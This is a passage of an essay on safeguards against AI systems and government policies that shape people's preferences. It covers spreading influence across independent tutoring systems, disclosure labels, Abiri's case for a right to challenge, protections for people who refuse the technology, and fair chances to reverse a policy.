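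Another safeguard is to divide influence among many sources. Suppose ten tutoring systems each teach a tenth of a country's children, and each shifts its pupils' tastes equally strongly but in an independent direction. The average shift across the whole generation will typically be about a third (1/√10) of what a single system would cause. Children whose tastes have moved in different directions can also argue with each other. This safeguard works only if the systems are independent, and ten tutors built on the same language model might all shift tastes the same way. The case for dividing influence applies at least as strongly to a ministry of education, which can make attendance compulsory.

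Disclosure helps people notice a change while they can still object. The AI Act already requires providers to make clear that a chatbot is a machine, but users can know this without knowing how it tends to affect them. A more useful label would give the results of a trial, such as how much a month's use reduces people's wish to confide in a friend. Governments could also disclose how they expect their own policies to change preferences. A council that expects a car-free centre to make people less fond of driving should say so before the vote.

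Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that, beyond receiving information, people should be able to see who made the rules that an AI system applies to them, understand the reasons, and bring a challenge before an impartial body. He defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that it is exercised rightfully. This belief matters in practice because people resist rules they think nobody had a right to make. But a government that can shape preferences may be able to shape this belief too, so the belief alone doesn't show that the power is rightful. The right to challenge is the most valuable part of his proposal, since a person can use it even when everyone else is content.

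Finally, people who refuse these technologies need protection. The tenth interpreter was free to decline the implant, but she lost her clients when she did. Protecting people like her might mean keeping some jobs open to them, or letting families choose a school without an AI tutor. This also benefits the rest of society, because those who refuse show roughly what everyone might have been like without the change. The comparison is imperfect, since people who refuse tend to be unusual to begin with. The right to refuse on behalf of others must also have limits. Parents who keep their children away from every outside influence are protecting their own values, and children need to be able to reject those values too.

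Some policies don't work if people who dislike them are exempt. A city centre can't be car-free, for example, if everyone who likes driving may still drive there. Residents who vote against such a policy and lose need a real chance to win a later vote, so the council should not sell the closed road or control the newspapers in which they argue for reopening it.
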